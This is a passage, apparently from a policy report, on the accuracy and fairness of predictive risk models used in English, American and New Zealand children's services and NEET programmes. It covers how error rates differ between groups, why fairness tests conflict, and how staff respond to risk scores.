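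Clayton and her colleagues thought that the results of the challenge and of their own study were similar. They agree on the main point, but the challenge is weaker evidence about councils' models than it first appears. Its data covered relatively few families in great detail, which makes it hard for a complicated method to identify which of 13,000 items matter. NERI covers about 250 times as many children, with only a few facts about each. The challenge also measured how close each prediction came to what happened to that child. A model can do badly on that measure and still be quite good at sorting children into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, which may be all a council needs to allocate mentors.

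Predictions over a shorter period tend to be more accurate. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, published a test of machine-learning models that predicted pupils' near-term academic problems, such as low grades. The models were moderately to highly accurate. School records were the strongest predictors, and removing data from child welfare and other human services hardly reduced accuracy.

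This suggests that an English council might gain less than it hopes from linking social care files to school registers, at least for predicting problems at school. It also shows that an accurate prediction is not always useful. Last term's grades predict next term's very well, but the pupil's teacher already knows them. A prediction is most useful when it is correct and differs from what staff expect.

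The American models were also more accurate in a large school district than in a smaller network of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. A small council that fits its own model may also get less accurate predictions, and would probably do better to adapt weights from national data and check them locally.

### Comparing a model with staff

Social workers with heavy caseloads and half an hour to read a referral also miss children at risk. If a model misses fewer while flagging the same number of children, its error rates may be acceptable even if they look bad on their own.

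A council could compare a model with its own staff by asking staff to rate a set of cases before they see any score, and then recording what happens to the children. If staff mark 50 cases out of 500 as most likely to escalate, the fair test is to compare how many of those 50 escalate with how many of the model's top 50 do. The council could also check whether the two lists miss the same children, because two moderately accurate methods that make different mistakes could be more useful together than either is alone.

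Neither Leicestershire's study nor NERI's data allows this comparison. Leicestershire's labels are the staff's own decisions, and NERI's data do not show which pupils their teachers were worried about. The American evidence that statistical tools often match or beat social workers' judgement comes from other tools and other records, so it gives no reason to trust a model with an AUC of 0.63.

For some of the outcomes that Clayton and colleagues studied, staff had already closed the case, presumably because they did not expect serious trouble. If the case later escalated, either they had been wrong or the family's circumstances had changed. If the 1,000 invented cases from earlier were all closed referrals, the model would flag 25 for a manager to reread, and ten of those would escalate. A random selection of 25 would include one or two that would escalate.

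This makes missing four in five less damning, because the council reads 25 files and finds ten children it would otherwise have overlooked. The other 40 are no worse off than before, as long as nobody treats the lack of a flag as reassurance. But the error rates are averages over eight outcomes, and the models for closed cases may have done worse than the average. The argument also assumes that a manager who rereads the file will see the danger and be able to do something about it, which an accurate model cannot guarantee.

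### What developers publish about accuracy

These three projects are unusual in publishing enough numbers to check. The 37 studies that Burke and colleagues selected from 5,393 records gave little information on error rates and rarely examined whether the models were biased. In many of the studies, the researchers nevertheless expected such tools to spread quickly, using linked datasets.

The unpublished results may be better or worse. A supplier with an accurate model has an obvious reason to publish the figures, so failure to publish may be a bad sign. Some councils, though, may never have counted the errors. Sanders told Community Care that it was now up to anyone who says predictive analytics works to publish how effective their models are.

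A single success rate is not enough to judge a model. Somerset council worked with the Behavioural Insights Team on an algorithm to identify cases that might recur. In a report quoted by Community Care, the council said that initial work indicated "a success rate of 95%". It is unclear what this measured. If it was overall accuracy, and 5% of cases recur, an algorithm that never flagged anyone would also be right 95% of the time. For seven of the eight outcomes in the What Works study, flagging nobody would have been right in at least 93% of cases.

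Clayton and colleagues advise managers who are considering a predictive tool to ask for its false positives, false negatives and level of bias against particular groups. Managers should also ask what share of all children the tool flags, because without that figure Leicestershire's recall of 83% looks like a success. They should also ask whether the tool was tested on cases that came after those it was trained on, and how well a simple rule, such as flagging children with fewer than five GCSE passes, would have done on the same children.

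## Checking whether errors fall unequally on groups

A model's overall error rate is an average across all children, so it can look acceptable even when the model misses most of the at-risk children in one group or wrongly flags many children in another. Developers can check for this by splitting the test results by sex, age, ethnicity or family income and counting the errors in each group. Deciding which pattern of errors would be fair is harder, because there are several reasonable definitions of fairness and a model usually cannot meet all of them.

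### Three tests

Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, list seven definitions of fairness that could apply to child welfare, and note that researchers have not agreed on when to use each one. Disputes about children's services mostly involve three of them. Below, *Y* is 1 if a child has the outcome, *F* is 1 if the model flags the child, *R* is the risk score and *G* is the group.

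- Equal false negative rates: among children who go on to have the outcome, the model misses the same share in every group. P(*F* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G*) does not depend on *G*.
- Equal false positive rates: among children who do not have the outcome, the model flags the same share in every group. P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*) does not depend on *G*.
- Equal meaning of a score: among children with the same score, the same share go on to have the outcome in every group. P(*Y* = 1 | *R*, *G*) does not depend on *G*. This is calibration, checked group by group.

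If staff see only a flag and not a score, the flag comes closest to meaning the same thing in each group when its precision is equal, that is, when it is right equally often in each group.

Another definition, statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of every group. This is hard to defend when the outcome is much more common in some groups than in others. A mentoring scheme that followed it would offer places to the same share of pupils in a group where one in 20 becomes NEET as in a group where one in five does.

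### Why the tests conflict

In the English data behind NERI, the NEET risk index, Addario and colleagues report that 18% of Black Caribbean pupils and 5% of Indian pupils later had a 12-month NEET spell. They warn that these figures do not explain why the groups differ and should not be read as the effect of ethnicity itself.

Suppose a model has 50% recall and 60% precision in both groups. It then misses half of the true cases in each group, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct.

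| Per 3,000 pupils | Black Caribbean | Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Later have a long NEET spell | 540 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 75 |
| Wrong flags | 180 | 50 |
| Do not have a long NEET spell | 2,460 | 2,850 |
| False positive rate | 7.3% | 1.8% |

A Black Caribbean pupil who is not going to have a long NEET spell is four times as likely to get a flag as an Indian pupil in the same position. The developer has not treated the groups differently in any obvious way. The gap follows from the arithmetic, with *r* for recall, *p* for precision and *b* for the base rate:

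false positive rate = *r* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

If *r* and *p* are the same in both groups, the false positive rate is proportional to *b*/(1 − *b*), the odds of the outcome, which are 0.22 for Black Caribbean pupils and 0.053 for Indian pupils. The false positive rates can match only if the base rates match, every flag is correct, or no flag is correct. A more accurate model would narrow the gap in percentage points, but would not close it while any of its flags were wrong.

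A council could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would lose precision or recall. If it kept recall at 50% and let the false positive rate for Indian pupils rise to 7.3%, the number of Indian pupils wrongly flagged would rise from 50 to about 209, and precision for that group would fall to 26%. It would more likely raise the cut-off for Black Caribbean pupils, and would then miss more than half of those who later become NEET.

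Giving every score the same meaning in both groups creates a similar problem. Suppose a simple model gives each pupil a risk of either 42% or 2%, and both figures are exactly right in both groups. Staff flag everyone at 42%. The two groups below have the same NEET rates as before, 18% and 5%.

| Per 2,000 pupils | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 42% | 800 | 150 |
| Scored 42% and later NEET | 336 | 63 |
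| Scored 2% | 1,200 | 1,850 |
| Scored 2% and later NEET | 24 | 37 |
| False negative rate | 7% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 5% |

The scores are as accurate as they could be about what they claim to measure, yet both error rates differ widely between the groups. The model misses more than a third of the future NEET pupils in the lower-rate group, and wrongly flags more than a quarter of the pupils in the higher-rate group who would not become NEET. A supplier who said that the scores mean the same for everyone would be right, and so would a campaigner who said that the tool raises more than five times as many false alarms about one group's children.

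Using a separate cut-off for each group could equalise one of the error rates across groups. Two pupils with the same risk would then get different treatment because of their ethnicity, which raises questions under equality law.

### Help and investigation

The choice between the tests depends mainly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an offer of mentoring, the more serious error is usually a miss, because the pupil loses help that might have kept them in education. A council running such a scheme should first check whether it misses a larger share of the pupils who need help in one group than in another. Wrong flags still matter, because they use up places and can embarrass pupils. García Mathewson (2023) reports in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that some pupils in Wisconsin found their "high risk" labels stigmatising.

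A wrong flag does far more harm if it leads to a child protection investigation. A family that has not hurt its child has a strong complaint if its ethnicity or postcode makes an investigation four times as likely. That complaint is about the false positive rate, because it compares families who have done nothing wrong. But the council also has to consider false negatives, because a missed case may leave a child in danger. No formula can determine how much extra intrusion on one group is acceptable to avoid missing children in that group, so the council has to decide.

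It matters most that a score represents the same risk in every group when staff work down a ranked list. If a score of 60 represents a higher risk in one group than in another, staff will reach some children in the first group too late, even if they follow the list exactly.

### Errors by group in Leicestershire

Lima Neto and colleagues tested whether their early help models had unequal false negative rates across groups. They chose this measure because false negatives are young people who would benefit from support but whom the model misses. The measure suits a service that families can refuse. For each pair of groups, they tested statistically whether the gap was larger than chance would usually produce.

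None of the three models showed a significant gap between boys and girls. The model for early help support, for example, missed 19% of girls and 16% of boys. Its miss rate ranged from 13% to 22% across five bands of area deprivation, based on the share of children in low-income families, and most of the differences were not significant.

Lima Neto and colleagues conclude that this model is not biased by sex or deprivation, a stronger claim than the test supports. About 1,400 children in the test data got early help. If half of them were girls, the margin of error on the three-point gap is about four points either way, so the true gap could be as large as seven points. The test also provides little evidence about very small groups. Children whose recorded gender was "other" made up 0.4% of the data, or about 17 children in the test set, and the researchers sensibly left them out of the comparison.

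The model for "some action", meaning less intensive help, had much larger gaps by age:

| Age at the decision | Missed by the "some action" model | Missed by the "no action" model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7.5 | 38% | 36% |
| 7.5 to 12.5 | 21% | 56% |
| Over 12.5 | 3% | 23% |

All of these differences between age groups were statistically significant. So was the difference by school attendance four years earlier. The "some action" model missed 36% of children who had attended half of their sessions or less, and 12% of the rest. This gap may largely reflect age, because the data probably show zero attendance for many of the younger children, who had not started school four years earlier.

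The model could get close to its 3% miss rate for teenagers by flagging nearly all of them. The median age was 12 among children it correctly flagged and six among those it correctly left unflagged, so the model seems to have relied heavily on age. If so, it probably also wrongly flagged many teenagers. Lima Neto and colleagues did not compare false positive rates, which would have shown whether this happened.

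The "some action" model could also miss a six-year-old because the child's record resembled those of children who got early help support, the most intensive option, and not because the child looked safe. A triage worker who saw all three models' predictions might then offer the child more help than staff had originally given. To tell whether the youngest children would lose out, the researchers would need to show what the other two models predicted for the ones this model missed.

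Calculating any of these error rates also means assuming that the staff's own decisions were correct, so similar miss rates for boys and girls cannot show that boys and girls with equal needs got equal help.

### What happened when the researchers corrected the gaps

Lima Neto and colleagues tried two methods of reducing the gaps. A threshold optimiser leaves the model unchanged and chooses a separate cut-off for each group. Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains the model many times, reweighting the training cases to bring the error rates closer together, and combines the resulting models.

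| Model | Groups compared | Separate cut-offs | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early help support | Sex and deprivation | Smaller gaps, more misses overall | Smaller gaps, more misses overall |
| Some action | Age and past attendance | Smaller gaps, misses up by more than 30 points in every group | Smallest gaps, fewer misses in most groups |
| No action | Age | Smaller gaps, more misses in every group | Smaller gaps, more misses in every group |

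Separate cut-offs for the "some action" model made miss rates more equal by raising them for every group. If the rise of more than 30 points applied to the age groups taken alone, the model would miss over a third of the teenagers instead of 3%, and more than two-thirds of the youngest children instead of 38%. A method that only has to equalise miss rates can miss more children in the groups where the model worked well, so a council should also limit how many it may miss in any group.

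Retraining the same model made it much fairer by the chosen test, but part of the improvement came from flagging more children. Recall rose from 80% to 85% and precision fell from 61% to 59%, which implies that the share of children flagged rose from about 74% to about 82%. Since 57% of all the children got "some action", a precision of 59% is barely better than picking at random. The retrained model therefore gives a triage worker even less help in telling children apart than the original did.

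### What "White" and "non-White" can hide

The Leicestershire researchers had data on ethnicity, but grouped the children as White or non-White because few were in the other categories. They found no significant difference in predictive performance between the two groups.

NERI's figures show how little such a comparison may reveal. Combining the published rates gives a long NEET spell for about 13% of White pupils and 11% of all other pupils. Those averages suggest that ethnicity hardly matters, but the separate groups are far apart:

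| Ethnic background | Had a 12-month NEET spell |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 3% |
| Indian | 5% |
| Black African | 10% |
| Pakistani | 12% |
| White British | 13% |
| Black Caribbean | 18% |
| Gypsy, Roma and Irish Traveller | 38% |

The school census classes Gypsy, Roma and Irish Traveller pupils as White. Dividing pupils into only White and non-White would therefore put the group with the highest rate in the same category as White British pupils, who outnumber them by more than 500 to one.

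Error rates can average out in the same way. If a model missed 5% of Indian children and 31% of Black Caribbean children, and the two groups were the same size, its combined miss rate would be 18%, close to the overall rate for Leicestershire's early help model. Small numbers make it hard for a single county to estimate each group's rate precisely, but merging the groups does not solve this. It would be more honest to publish the separate figures with their wide margins of error, and better still to pool data from several councils.

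### Why ethnicity added little to the NEET index

Addario and colleagues had enough data to study small groups. When they added sex and ethnicity to the Year 11 model, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a future NEET pupil above one who does not become NEET) did not increase, and other measures of fit improved only slightly. They left both characteristics out, partly for this reason and partly because they wanted the index to focus on things schools and services can act on.

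This is useful evidence that most of the ethnic differences in NEET rates overlap with differences in exam results, poverty and the other factors in the model. It does not show that the model's errors fall equally on each group.

The AUC is an average over the whole population, so small groups have very little effect on it. Black Caribbean pupils are 1.4% of the sample, and Gypsy, Roma and Traveller pupils are only about one in 700. In about 97% of the pairs of pupils used to calculate the AUC, neither pupil is Black Caribbean, so the model could do badly for Black Caribbean pupils without visibly lowering the AUC.

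The other reason is that the tests conflict. Even if NERI's scores meant the same for every group, the false positive and false negative rates would probably differ, because the groups have different NEET rates. Adding ethnicity to the model might bring the meaning of the scores closer together across groups, but it would not make those error rates equal.

NERI takes five points off a Year 11 pupil's score if their first language is not English. The same deduction covers Chinese and Indian pupils, who rarely had long NEET spells, Bangladeshi pupils, 12% of whom did, and Roma pupils who speak another language at home. If the deduction is too large for some of these groups, as it may be, the index will rank their pupils too low and a council will miss more of those who need help.

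Addario and colleagues count prediction errors for all pupils together, not by sex or ethnicity. Their sample includes roughly 2,700 Black Caribbean pupils and 570 Gypsy, Roma and Traveller pupils who had a long NEET spell, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about two percentage points for the first group and four for the second. A table of NEET rates by score band and ethnicity would show whether a score of 40 indicates the same risk in each group. Councils should ask for the miss rates by group and this table before they use the index to allocate places.

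Checking for ethnic bias requires ethnicity data even if the model does not use them. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis say that leaving out a sensitive characteristic is an ineffective safeguard, because other variables can stand in for it. A postcode, for example, may reveal a good deal about ethnicity in a segregated city. If a developer deletes the ethnicity column, the indirect effect remains, but nobody can measure it.

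### How the records make errors unequal

Unequal errors often begin with the records. A suspension, for example, depends on a school's decision as well as a pupil's behaviour, and schools in England have long suspended Black Caribbean and Gypsy and Roma pupils at well above the average rate. If two groups of 1,000 pupils behave identically and have the same prospects, but their schools suspend 100 in one group and 50 in the other, a checklist that gives a point for suspension will give it to twice as many pupils in the first group. Among pupils who were one point short of the cut-off, twice as many in the first group will then be flagged, and the extra flags will not reflect any difference in their prospects.

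How much this matters depends on the weight a model gives to suspensions. A suspension adds one of the seven points a pupil needs to reach Blackpool's high-risk band, whereas a suspension in Year 11 adds only two points out of 100 in NERI. Fitting weights to outcomes therefore limits the damage in this case but does not remove it. The model uses the same weight for all pupils, even if a suspension is a weaker warning sign in a group that schools suspend more readily. Analysts can test for this by comparing what later happened to suspended pupils in each group.

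Unrecorded need has the opposite effect. An autism diagnosis adds eight points to a Year 11 pupil's NERI score, so an autistic pupil whose school has not noticed scores lower than a diagnosed classmate with the same difficulties. If schools are slower to recognise autism in one group, the model will miss more of that group's pupils. Qualifications can cause the same kind of problem. Staff in Blackpool said that many pupils there do not sit standard GCSEs, so the NERI team counted a wider range of equivalent awards. Otherwise, a pupil who had done well on a vocational course could have looked like one who had passed nothing.

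Families who rely on public services leave more records than those who can pay privately. A parent who gets help for a drinking problem from a council service may appear in the council's files, while one who pays a private clinic probably will not. This makes some poorer families look riskier than equally troubled richer ones. The difference in records can also distort outcomes that depend on someone reporting a concern, such as protection plans.

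Errors in the outcome are the more dangerous kind, because ordinary fairness tests cannot detect them. Suppose 100 children suffer harm in each of two groups. Services record the harm to 80 of them in the poorer group and 40 in the richer group. A model flags 70% of the recorded cases in each group and none of the unrecorded ones:

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Children harmed | 100 | 100 |
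| Harm recorded | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged by the model | 56 | 28 |
| Miss rate in the records | 30% | 30% |
| True miss rate | 44% | 72% |

The test would show perfect equality, although the model misses far more of the harmed children in richer families. Harm would also appear to be twice as common among the poor. Training the model on more data of the same kind would only make it reproduce the error more closely.

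Predicting a different outcome sometimes helps. The first version of the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted repeat referrals and over-represented Black children, so its developers later limited it to predicting removal from home. NEET outcomes have the advantage that they rarely depend on professionals' suspicions. If suspension or poor recording of special needs distorts a NEET score, comparing the score with those outcomes has a reasonable chance of revealing the distortion.

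### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An American system shows that the tests can give opposite results in practice. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to predict which pupils would finish high school within four years of starting. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Each year the state trained new models, including boosted trees, on the five most recent year groups whose results it knew. The models used more than 40 pieces of information, such as test scores, race, sex, family income and the make-up of the school. The main users were high school counsellors, who consulted the predictions when sorting each new intake.

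The score represented a pupil's chance of graduating on time, from 0 to 100, so a low score meant a high risk. The state set the cut-off at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error, usually about three points. A pupil was "high risk" if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, and "moderate" risk if the cut-off fell within the margin around their score. About 11% of pupils were high risk and 6% moderate.

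The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 in Perdomo and colleagues' data on roughly 215,000 pupils. About 97% of low-risk pupils and 83% of moderate-risk pupils graduated on time, but so did just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. Some of the high-risk pupils may have graduated on time because of the label, although the evidence that it helped is weak.

In April 2023 the journalist Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, an American news site, that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found a different imbalance, in which the system exaggerated the risk for both White and non-White pupils, but much more for White pupils. Of the White pupils with a score of about 35, 80% graduated on time. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores of about 60. A school working up from the lowest scores would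 therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

One of these findings suggests that the system was too quick to flag Black and Hispanic pupils, and the other that it put non-White pupils too far down the list. Both can be true if "false alarms" means the share of eventual graduates whom the system flagged (the false positive rate). In 2019/20 more than 94% of White pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils. If recall and precision had been equal for the two groups, the false positive rate for Black pupils would have been about five times as high. The difference in graduation rates could therefore produce a much higher false positive rate for Black pupils even if the scores understated their risk relative to White pupils.

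Correcting either problem would tend to worsen the other. Making a given score correspond to the same risk in every group would move more non-White pupils up the list, including some who were going to graduate anyway. Reducing false alarms about Black pupils would mean flagging fewer of them, and so missing more who were going to drop out. For a programme that offers tutoring, missing those pupils looks worse than flagging some who would have graduated, provided that the tutoring works and the label does not discourage pupils. García Mathewson reports that teachers lacked proper training in interpreting and responding to the labels, which makes both conditions doubtful.

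The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said in its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* that it used demographic information so that the system could compare each pupil with the most similar earlier pupils. After the report in The Markup, a spokesman told García Mathewson that the department had known of concerns for some time, was studying the system and was considering changes. The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it evaluated their future, and told districts to keep using local data. Its notice gave no reason for the withdrawal.

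Perdomo and colleagues suggest a way to avoid scoring individual pupils. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that information about schools and districts predicts dropping out nearly as well as information about each pupil. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Sending extra money and staff to such schools would not require labelling any child.

It is uncertain whether this would work as well in England. Addario and colleagues found that differences between local authorities made up only 3.4% of the variation in long NEET spells, before allowing for pupils' characteristics. This suggests that targeting whole local authorities would miss most of the pupils who need help. Targeting schools might do better, but their published results do not include differences between schools. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against assuming that their findings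 hold in places unlike Wisconsin.

### Māori children in New Zealand

A 2015 study by New Zealand researchers Wilson, Tumen and colleagues found unequal results in a model meant to identify newborn babies at risk of abuse or neglect. Māori children made up 69% of those with the highest 5% of risk scores, but 61% of those known to services to have been maltreated by age two, according to Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis.

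The gap is a reason for concern, but it does not show what is wrong with the model. The number of flags in a group equals its recorded cases multiplied by recall and divided by precision. On these figures, recall divided by precision was about 1.4 times as high for Māori children as for others. Either the model missed a smaller share of the maltreated Māori children, or a larger share of its flags on Māori children were wrong, or both. An accurate score can produce a similar gap. In the earlier example with risks of 42% and 2%, the higher-rate group accounts for 78% of the pupils who become NEET and 84% of the flags.

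The distinction may not reassure a Māori family, since a flag could lead officials to visit them. The record of "known" maltreatment also depends partly on which families officials were already watching. If services have investigated Māori families more readily, the 61% figure could overstate their share of all maltreatment, and the real imbalance in the flags would be larger.

Wilson's team tried to correct the gap by building one model for Māori children and another for everyone else. *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) reports that this did not have the desired effect. That is not very surprising, because although separate models can give the same fact a different weight in each group, they are still trained on the same recorded outcomes, and the groups' base rates still differ.

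Wilson's team checked whether errors fell unequally on groups, but few of the studies reviewed by Hall and colleagues did. The review covered 15 studies, published between January 2010 and March 2020, that used machine learning to predict child welfare outcomes and recommended how to act on the predictions. Six considered ethics, equity or bias when designing or introducing the model, and only three evaluated the model for any of them. One of those three examined whether the existing system made too many unfounded referrals, rather than how errors were distributed across groups. Only four of the 15 acknowledged that heavier surveillance of some communities could distort their data.

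The review covers only academic publications, so it leaves out systems that agencies bought from private suppliers and never described in a journal. More than half of the models that the reviewers could rate had good or excellent overall accuracy. As Hall and colleagues point out, a model can get such a rating by accurately predicting biased decisions.

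## What happens when staff use the scores

The error rates in the last two sections describe the scores alone. Before a score affects a child, someone has to read it, compare it with what they know and find a service that has room. Staff may help a child the model missed, or ignore a correct warning.

### From a flag to an offer of help

The fullest account from England is Youth Futures Foundation's *Research into the use and effectiveness of Risk of NEET Indicators (RONIs)* (2026), for which IFF Research studied seven councils. IFF had planned to review published evidence on the indicators but found too few evaluations, so it instead held 27 interviews with staff from councils, schools and careers organisations between June and November 2025. An eighth council dropped out because too few local people would take part, so the remaining seven may be more committed than most.

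In the area that the study calls Council C, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The council's system combines education, social care, youth justice and health records. It updates each pupil's score, from 0 to 3, every day.
2. In January, the careers team sends schools a list of the Year 10 and 11 pupils who score 2 or 3.
3. Careers leads in schools check the list against what they know and amend it.
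4. In February, schools refer the Year 11 pupils most at risk for careers guidance, sometimes with help with applications, mental health or travel.
5. A named council contact supports these pupils through the summer and the first six weeks of the next term.
6. In September, the council tells schools which leavers are not enrolled anywhere. In November it sends a fuller record of the support they received and what they are doing.

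Other councils divide the work differently:

| Council | Who draws up the list | How school staff contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each school, using its own indicators | They choose up to 30 Year 11 pupils |
| B | A careers company working for the council | A careers adviser in each school works with the company |
| C | The council | They amend the yearly list |
| D | The school and the council, separately | They review pupils on whom the two scores differ |
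| E | The council, using machine learning | They compare the results with their own knowledge |
| F | Council staff and heads of year, in a yearly meeting | They help decide each pupil's level of risk |
| G | The council, in a spreadsheet sent each April | They add their own information in school |

Schools also differ in who sees the results. Some careers leads pass them to heads of year and form tutors, who see the pupils most often. Others don't share them with teachers because they worry that a "high risk" label will lower expectations. Both choices are reasonable, but unless a council knows which one a school made, it cannot tell whether the list reached anyone who could act on it.

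### How schools correct the lists

All seven councils rely on school staff to add what the records leave out, such as a recent bereavement or parents' divorce. Staff also take pupils off the list if the pupils have a supportive family or already get enough help. Two councils had stopped using broad lists of indicators because the lists flagged too many pupils who were not at risk. One was Council A, where free school meals had been a particular problem as an indicator. But schools there thought the council had stopped for financial reasons.

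Corrections can also remove useful flags. A member of staff in Council G said the tool worked best for pupils who seemed to be doing fine at school but had something else going on. A careers lead is most likely to cross these pupils off. A council could find out whether corrections help by recording the original score, the change and the reason, then checking what happened to the pupils. But Council G's schools do not send their corrections back, and one school in Council C converts the scores into its own red, amber and green ratings without telling the council.

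Limited capacity also changes the list. Council A set a maximum of 30 pupils per school because its support team could not take more, so a school with 60 pupils at risk gets no more places than a school with 30. The team mostly works with pupils whom schools rate amber, because those rated red usually have other services and may not be ready for careers advice. This could be a good use of places if amber pupils benefit more, but the council has not tested whether they do. Another council, which sent evidence to IFF Research, found that pupils within a certain range of attendance engaged best with its support, and added that range to its tool. This brings the tool closer to predicting who will benefit as well as who is at risk, although pupils may engage with a service without benefiting from it.

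Earlier scores do not always lead to earlier help. Council C's system rates pupils from Year 9, but a careers lead there uses the Year 10 list only for awareness and starts offering support in Year 11. Council A's own service starts in February of Year 11. Schools told IFF that this was too late.

### The council with a machine-learning model

Council E used outside funding to hire a data scientist, who trained a model on data about past pupils. The model uses records from schools, youth justice, the NHS, adult and children's social care, and the Department for Work and Pensions. Schools receive a rating for each of a pupil's vulnerabilities and suggestions for matching support. The council uses the model for Years 7 to 11 and is extending it to Year 6. It trains staff to treat the output as a guide that does not replace their knowledge of the child.

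Council E expects its model to become more accurate as it adds new year groups, but this depends on the outcomes the council records. It was the only one of the seven councils in IFF Research's "high" band for unknown activity, meaning it did not know what more than 3% of its 16 and 17-year-olds were doing. More data with the same gap will not correct the model, and successful support will distort it unless the council records who received help.

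Schools reported that the pupils the model identified closely matched those they had already identified themselves. The Careers Hub, which coordinates careers work between local schools, took this as a sign that the model works, but it could equally mean that the model adds little. The useful test is to see what happens to the pupils the model and the school disagree about.

Meanwhile, a local service that helped teenagers with college applications and interviews had closed for lack of money. The council therefore has less of this help to offer pupils who need it, although it can now identify them more systematically.

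### What the councils know about results

None of the seven councils had carried out a formal impact evaluation. Their staff generally thought the tools worked, and some had seen fewer pupils become NEET. One interviewee in Council D said 98% to 99% of Year 11 leavers had a positive outcome by November, but there was no comparison to show how many would have had one without the tool.

Schools in Council A also considered their methods effective, but because pupils they had flagged later became NEET. This is some evidence that the methods predict accurately, but it also means the support did not prevent the outcome for those pupils. Almost any result will count as success if schools and councils treat a fall in NEET numbers as evidence that the tool prevents NEET, and flagged pupils becoming NEET as evidence that it predicts well.

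Council G wanted to look up the previous scores of pupils who had become NEET. This would at least have shown how many the tool had missed, but the council told IFF Research that it did not have the staff time.

### Following, ignoring and justifying

Staff may accept a score even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, is a particular danger when staff are rushed or poorly trained. Hall and colleagues note that researchers warned in 1990 against using statistical risk tools to make up for inadequate training and resources.

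The best recent evidence suggests that child welfare staff are unlikely to change a decision to fit a risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to history and to certain risk factors, or lacked context, but they did not object to the tools on principle.

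Staff who criticise a score may well be right, since models rely on old records and miss context. But those weaknesses are also present when the score agrees with the caseworker. If staff mention them only when they disagree with the score, it can support a decision they have already made but never change it. The case file may then appear to contain two independent reasons for the decision, although the caseworker and the model probably relied on much of the same history.

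Staff who ignored medium NEET scores would miss many of the pupils who need help. In NERI, more than half of the pupils who later had a long NEET spell were in the medium-risk band. Careers staff may not behave like child welfare caseworkers, but a council should check before assuming that they will act on medium scores.

Some workers also try to influence the score. Moon and colleagues cite field studies in which caseworkers gamed the models, or tried to guess how particular facts affected the results, to serve their clients better. A worker who learns that one answer raises a family's score can give that answer to get the family a service. That may help the family, but it makes the records less reliable for training the next model.

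Staff reactions to the scores limit what a developer can achieve by adjusting the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research by Cowgill and Stevenson, who argue that building social preferences into a prediction could backfire if decision-makers who do not share those preferences ignore the predictions. For example, if a council reduced the weight on a poverty measure to make the scores fairer, staff might trust the scores less and return to their own judgement.

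### Allegheny County's screening tool

The best-studied tool of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Pittsburgh and its suburbs. It helps staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to send an investigator. Reports that meet the legal definition of abuse are handled separately. The tool matters most for "general protective services" calls, about problems such as poor supervision, unsafe housing, truancy or a parent's drug use. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that Allegheny County received more than 10,000 of these calls in 2016, and noted that some of these problems come from poverty and are not necessarily signs of abuse.

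The tool draws on hundreds of pieces of information about each person involved in the call. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) says the tool predicts the likelihood of a later foster care placement. A high score therefore means that children with similar records often entered care, but it does not mean that the allegation in the call is true.

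Call screeners see a score from 1 to 20 alongside the caller's allegations. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, but a supervisor can override it. County officials have said from the start that the tool is meant to assist staff, not replace them.

There is some evidence that staff discretion matters. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging because staff did not know which scores were wrong, so they must have been using other information.

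Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of the county's decisions with what would have happened if staff had followed the score alone. If they had, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. The actual gap was nine points. Interviews suggested that screeners had looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

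The comparison is a strong argument against automating the decision, and against judging the tool's effect on families from the scores alone. It does not show that every override was right. Some of the extra Black children who would have been investigated under the score alone may have been in danger, and a gap in investigation rates can arise from different base rates as well as from bias. The comparison also cannot show what staff would have done without the tool, because it compares staff who had the tool with the tool alone.

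### What Allegheny's evaluation measured

Allegheny County commissioned two evaluations of its screening tool. The consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates examined how the tool had changed call screeners' work, and Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University led the study of its impact (Allegheny County, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The county's Department of Human Services published a summary of his results in April 2019, titled *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

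The impact study compared screening decisions before and after August 2016, when the tool was introduced. Staff identified more children whom investigators then judged to need further help, without investigating a larger share of children overall. The gap between Black and White children in the rate of opened cases narrowed. The study found no sign that call screeners had become more consistent, which was one of the reasons for having a tool.

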